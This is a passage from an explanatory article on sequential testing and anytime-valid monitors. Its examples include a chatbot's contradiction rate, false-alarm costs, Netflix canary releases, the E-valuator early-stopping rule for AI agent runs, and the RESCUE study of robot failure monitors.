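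Fischer's own monitor always gives a verdict and a confidence level. It finds the Markov chain that best explains the observations so far and checks whether that chain would satisfy the requirement. The verdict is certain to be right eventually, and the confidence then grows without limit. This guarantee requires a system with finitely many states and a known lower bound on its transition probabilities. An early verdict may still be wrong, and the confidence level doesn't limit the chance of error because it is a likelihood ratio.

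### The average at the alarm is biased

In the earlier ten-answer run, the alarm went off after the third contradiction. Dividing 3 by 10 to estimate the chatbot's contradiction rate gives 30%, but estimates made this way are too high on average, because the monitor stops when contradictions have been unusually frequent.

With a stake of 5, wealth can reach 20 only if more than 14% of the answers so far were contradictions. If the true rate is 10%, the observed rate at every alarm is therefore too high. If the true rate is 28.75%, the observed rate at the alarm averages about 42%. In a fifth of runs, the alarm comes within three answers, when the observed rate is either 67% or 100%.

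The interval, by contrast, is still valid at the alarm. In the ten-answer run it supports the statement "the rate is above 5.5%", which is much weaker than "the rate is 30%" but has a guarantee. To get an unbiased estimate, the shop can score a fixed number of new answers after the alarm and use only those.

Suppose a thousand shops have the same fault and each stops at its own alarm. If they average their percentages, they get about 42%. If they instead add up all their contradictions and divide by the total number of answers, they get very close to 28.75%. The second calculation works because a shop with an early alarm contributes few answers to the total, whereas in the first its extreme percentage counts as much as any other. (The result behind this is known as Wald's identity, and it requires independent answers.)

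The bias goes the other way when a developer ends a test at the first "met" verdict. If the developer publishes the average up to that point, it will tend to understate the error rate.

### What it costs to wait, and to act

Suppose the chatbot's contradiction rate rises to 28.75% and the shop would otherwise review it after 200 answers. The bettor with a stake of 5 raises the alarm after about 10 answers, which spares customers about 55 contradictions in the other 190 ($190\times0.2875\approx55$). Overshoot lengthens the average wait to almost 13 answers, which adds less than one contradiction on average.

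Smaller faults do more total harm before the alarm, despite doing less per answer, because the wait for the alarm grows faster than the excess contradiction rate shrinks. With the ideal stake, a contradiction rate of 28.75% produces about 2.4 contradictions beyond the permitted 5% before the alarm. That number rises to 7 at a rate of 10%, 16 at 7%, and 30 at 6%.

The shop must weigh these savings against the cost of false alarms. Even with a false-alarm probability of 5%, more than 5% of alarms can be false. Suppose one chatbot in ten has the 28.75% fault and the rest are exactly at the limit. The wealth of 25.4 after the ten-answer run is the likelihood ratio between the two rates. Multiplying it by the prior odds of 1 to 9 gives odds of 25.4 to 9 that the chatbot is faulty, which means a 26% chance that the alarm is false.

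How long should the shop wait, then? Let $\pi$ be the share of faulty chatbots, $q$ their contradiction rate, and $F$ the cost of a false alarm, with one contradictory answer as the unit. The cost of a false alarm includes the good work that the suspension interrupts. If a fault is present from the first answer, the expected cost of a monitor with error level $\alpha$ is roughly

$$\pi\,q\,\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{g}+(1-\pi)\,\alpha F,$$

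where $g$ is the growth of log-wealth per answer, 0.298 in this example. The first term is the harm done before a correct alarm, and the second is the cost of false ones. The total is lowest at

$$\alpha=\frac{\pi\,q}{(1-\pi)\,g\,F}.$$

The table gives the results when one chatbot in ten has a fault. The calculations leave out overshoot and use $\alpha$ as the false-alarm probability, though the actual probability is usually lower.

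| Cost of a false alarm, in contradictory answers | Best $\alpha$ | Answers until the alarm | Expected cost, best $\alpha$ | Expected cost, $\alpha=5\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.4% | 10 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1.1% | 15 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.11% | 23 | 0.76 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.011% | 31 | 0.98 | 45 |

The usual 5% level is right only if a false alarm is about as bad as two contradictory answers. If it is as bad as 100, the shop should wait for about 13 more answers, which cuts its expected loss by five sixths. Even a perfect review after 200 answers has an expected loss of 5.75 contradictory answers, because a tenth of the chatbots would by then have given 57.5 each. A monitor at the 5% level does worse than this review once a false alarm is as bad as more than about 120 contradictory answers, but a monitor with the best $\alpha$ does better in every row.

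### Choosing a policy under a deadline

Delay also matters when a program that queries a language model has to return its answer within a few seconds. In that time, it might take one answer or sample several and vote. The samples that CITE and CGES save matter more under such a deadline, because even a correct answer is useless if it arrives late.

In *Deadline-Valid Replay*, Gao compares four such policies on recorded runs of Qwen2.5 models, using prompts from four benchmarks and three deadlines. Each policy scores 1 on a prompt if it gives the right answer before the deadline and 0 otherwise. Gao then uses a betting test to check whether one policy really does better than another.

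The leading policy changed with the task and the deadline, but none of the leads was conclusive. The highest final wealth in any comparison was 3.675, against the 20 needed at $\alpha=0.05$. In that comparison, the two policies scored differently on only three of 120 prompts. A bettor who staked everything on all three could have doubled her money only three times, from 1 to 8. Reaching 20 takes at least five disagreements, all in the same direction. Allowing for all 72 pairwise comparisons would raise the threshold to 1,440, which takes at least eleven such disagreements.

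A team can still switch from its present policy. If two policies cost the same and switching is free, the team loses nothing by picking the one that is ahead. It needs stronger evidence if the apparent leader costs more to run, or if the team wants to publish a claim that this policy is better.

### Testing software releases at Netflix

Acting early is most attractive when a false alarm does little harm, as is often the case in software releases. Lindon describes "canary tests", in which a company installs a new version on a small random subset of devices and compares them with devices still running the old one. If app-load times or playback interruptions get worse, the company aborts the release. A false alarm delays an update that may have been fine, while a missed fault would reach every user.

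At Netflix, the monitoring program stops a bad release automatically, so the developer doesn't have to watch a dashboard. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon et al., 2022) reports that sequential tests caught real bugs and slowdowns before full release. A developer can specify that longer delays are worse, and the test then checks whether the whole distribution has shifted toward longer delays. This can reveal a change that barely affects the average.

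A company can also shorten the test by reducing noise in the comparison. Some devices are slower than others whichever version they run, and regression adjustment subtracts the part of each measurement that is predictable from other information about the device. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) applies this to a streaming test in which each device had an even chance of getting the new version. The adjusted confidence sequence allowed a decision clearly sooner than the unadjusted one.

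An alarm doesn't identify which code change caused the problem. Lindon expects AI agents to take over part of the work of finding and fixing the cause. An agent would read the changes, guess the cause, edit the code and run another canary test. It could repeat this indefinitely, building each new hypothesis on earlier results. If an agent ran 100 tests at the 5% level on ideas that were all wrong, about five would look right, and the agent might use its next experiments to follow them up.

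Lindon therefore wants agents to use methods that limit the expected share of false findings as the list of experiments grows. He calls formal statistical guarantees the only protection, which seems too strong. An agent could also repeat a test on new devices before relying on a surprising result, though that would take longer.

### Stopping an agent's run early

An agent that searches the web or writes code may take many steps before it gives an answer, and all of them are wasted if the answer is wrong. Developers often use a verifier, a second model that scores the run after each step. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) turns these scores into a rule for stopping runs that will probably fail. The null hypothesis is that the run will end in a correct answer.

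The bettor's wealth after step $t$ is

$$M_t=\frac{p_0(S_1,\dots,S_t)}{p_1(S_1,\dots,S_t)},$$

where $S_1,\dots,S_t$ are the verifier's scores so far, $p_0$ is their probability density in runs that fail, and $p_1$ is their density in runs that succeed. This is the likelihood-ratio bet from the shop example, applied to whole sequences of scores, so the scores may depend on one another in any way. If both densities were known, Ville's inequality would limit the chance of ever stopping a run that would have succeeded to $\alpha$. The rule doesn't limit the share of failing runs that it misses, or the share of its alarms that are false.

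In practice, the densities are unknown, and Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio from past runs. For each step they fit a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that predicts the chance of success from the scores so far. If $f$ is that chance and $\pi_1$ is the overall share of successful runs, the estimated wealth is

$$\hat M_t=\frac{1-f}{f}\cdot\frac{\pi_1}{1-\pi_1}.$$

Suppose 60% of runs succeed. If the scores lower a run's predicted chance of success to 20%, wealth is $4\times1.5=6$. Wealth passes 20 once the predicted chance falls below about 7%.

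An estimated ratio isn't exactly a fair bet, so the threshold of $1/\alpha$ loses its guarantee. In a test on chess games, with a chess engine as the verifier, this threshold gave too many false alarms at low values of $\alpha$. For short runs, the threshold is higher than necessary because Ville's inequality allows for a run that never ends. The recommended version therefore sets the threshold from data. It records the highest value of $\hat M_t$ in each of a set of past successful runs that were not used to fit the regression, then picks a threshold that few of these peaks exceed. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of past runs, the rule then stops at most a share $\alpha$ of future successful runs.

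The proof of this second guarantee doesn't use betting and works for any running score, because a run triggers an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold. One baseline applies the same kind of threshold directly to the verifier's scores, and also kept false alarms within the limit. Betting makes the rule better at catching failures. At $\alpha=0.4$ on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, failing runs lasted 3.2 steps on average with E-valuator and 4.3 with that baseline.

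The guarantee needs past runs from the same agent, verifier and type of task, and a label showing whether each run's final answer was correct. Nobody has to label single steps. The number of successful runs used to set the threshold must be at least

$$\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)},$$

which is 59 if $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 5%. With fewer, the method never stops any run. The experiments used half the data to fit the regression and half to set the threshold. If 58% of runs succeed, an operator needs roughly 200 labelled runs in total to get 59 successful ones in the second half. This fits the finding that a few hundred were enough. With 100, the results varied more.

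Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of maths and general questions, with two tool-using agents and Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial reasoning model. The method kept false alarms within the limit on all six sets, although the verifiers were mediocre at separating good runs from bad. They scored from 0.59 to 0.70 on a common measure of this ability, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

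Better-calibrated scores would not give the same protection. Sadhuka and colleagues construct a perfectly calibrated verifier that assigns 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the remaining 1% a 50% chance. An operator who stops every run with a chance below 1% would lose about half of the runs that would have succeeded, even though each stopped run had only a 0.5% chance. Of every 100,000 runs, the first group contains 99,000 and produces 495 successes, while the second produces 500.

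In the first version of the paper, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 58% of the problems on the MATH benchmark when every run continued to the end. With early stopping, it solved 50% and used 81% of the tokens. Stopping based on the verifier's scores alone, with or without recalibration, used over 95% of the tokens to keep as many correct answers.

E-valuator is clearly the better stopping rule here, but whether to stop at all is less clear. Stopping saves 19% of the tokens but loses 14% of the correct answers, so tokens per correct answer fall by only 6%. Stopping is worthwhile only if the operator values a correct answer at less than about 2.4 times the tokens that an average problem uses. Sadhuka and colleagues suggest restarting bad runs instead of abandoning them, but warn that this may break the method's assumptions.

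### Acting on a robot's alarms

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of acting on alarms. The researchers studied two robot policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They used a simulator, where a run can be saved and restored, so they could return to the same moment many times and compare continuing with intervening. They collected 1,562 runs, 262 of which failed, and simulated 128,340 continuations.

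Whether a failing run could still succeed depended on what the robot did next. OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark of disturbed manipulation tasks. In 14 of those runs, the policy had an estimated 50% or better chance of success from at least one saved moment if it just continued. That number rose to 33 if the robot first ran a script that made it pause, let go of the object and pull back its arm. In 32 runs, neither option reached 50% at any saved moment. The last moment at which the script gave a 50% chance typically came at step 64 of 220. For deliberately weakened versions of the policy, however, the script reduced the number of failures that could still have been rescued.

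Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then calculated the penalty for resetting the robot at each alarm and starting again. One reset counts as 1 unit, and the time for a typical successful run counts as 0.1. The table shows the results for a monitor that raises an alarm when the arm has made no progress for some time.

| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that fail without intervention | 13.7% | 11.4% |
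| Failing runs with an alarm | 88% | 52% |
| Average step of those alarms, out of 220 | 133 | 129 |
| Highest affordable false-alarm rate | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Measured false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

Intervening helps only if false alarms are rare, because a correct alarm saves little. For OpenVLA-OFT, stopping a failing run at step 133 saves 87 steps, or about 0.09 units, and the robot still needs a reset. A false alarm adds about 1.24 units, for a reset and a replacement run that may fail. One false alarm therefore cancels the savings from about 14 correct ones, and successful runs are more than six times as common as failures. Compared with never intervening, this monitor added 0.08 units per completed task. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would break even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3%.

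In the study's two main conditions, one for each policy on LIBERO-Plus, no real monitor was shown to have a lower cost than never intervening. Replacing the reset with the pause-and-release script cut the extra cost to between a third and a thirteenth of what it had been, but still didn't produce a clear gain. The researchers also chose alarm thresholds to minimise cost instead of aiming for a set false-alarm rate. In five of eight cases, the chosen threshold led to no alarms on new data.

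The same monitors did well on the usual measures of detection, passing 61 of 75 checks of accuracy and timing, but they passed none of the 15 checks that compared their cost with that of never intervening. Some of the accuracy was an artefact, because every failed run lasted the full 220 steps while most successful ones ended sooner. A program that only counted steps separated the two perfectly. On the early part of each run alone, the no-progress monitor's score fell from 0.98 to 0.64 on the scale from 0.5 to 1.

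These monitors had no anytime-valid guarantee. The researchers tuned each threshold on separate runs to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs, but on new runs the rate ranged from 2.3% to an average of 26.5% for a monitor that reads the policy's internal states. A proven limit on this rate would have prevented the worst overruns, but a monitor that used its full 5% allowance would still have raised about five times as many false alarms as were tolerable in the OpenVLA-OFT case. A limit also doesn't ensure that an alarm comes in time or keep the response from making things worse, as happened with the filter Han and Qu studied.

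The result depends on how often the robot fails and how bad each failure is. On weakened policies, which failed more often, one monitor did better than never intervening in three of six tests. The simulator also doesn't count damage. If each failure caused damage equivalent to about 0.6 resets, and stopping at the alarm always prevented it, the no-progress monitor for OpenVLA-OFT would break even at its measured false-alarm rate.
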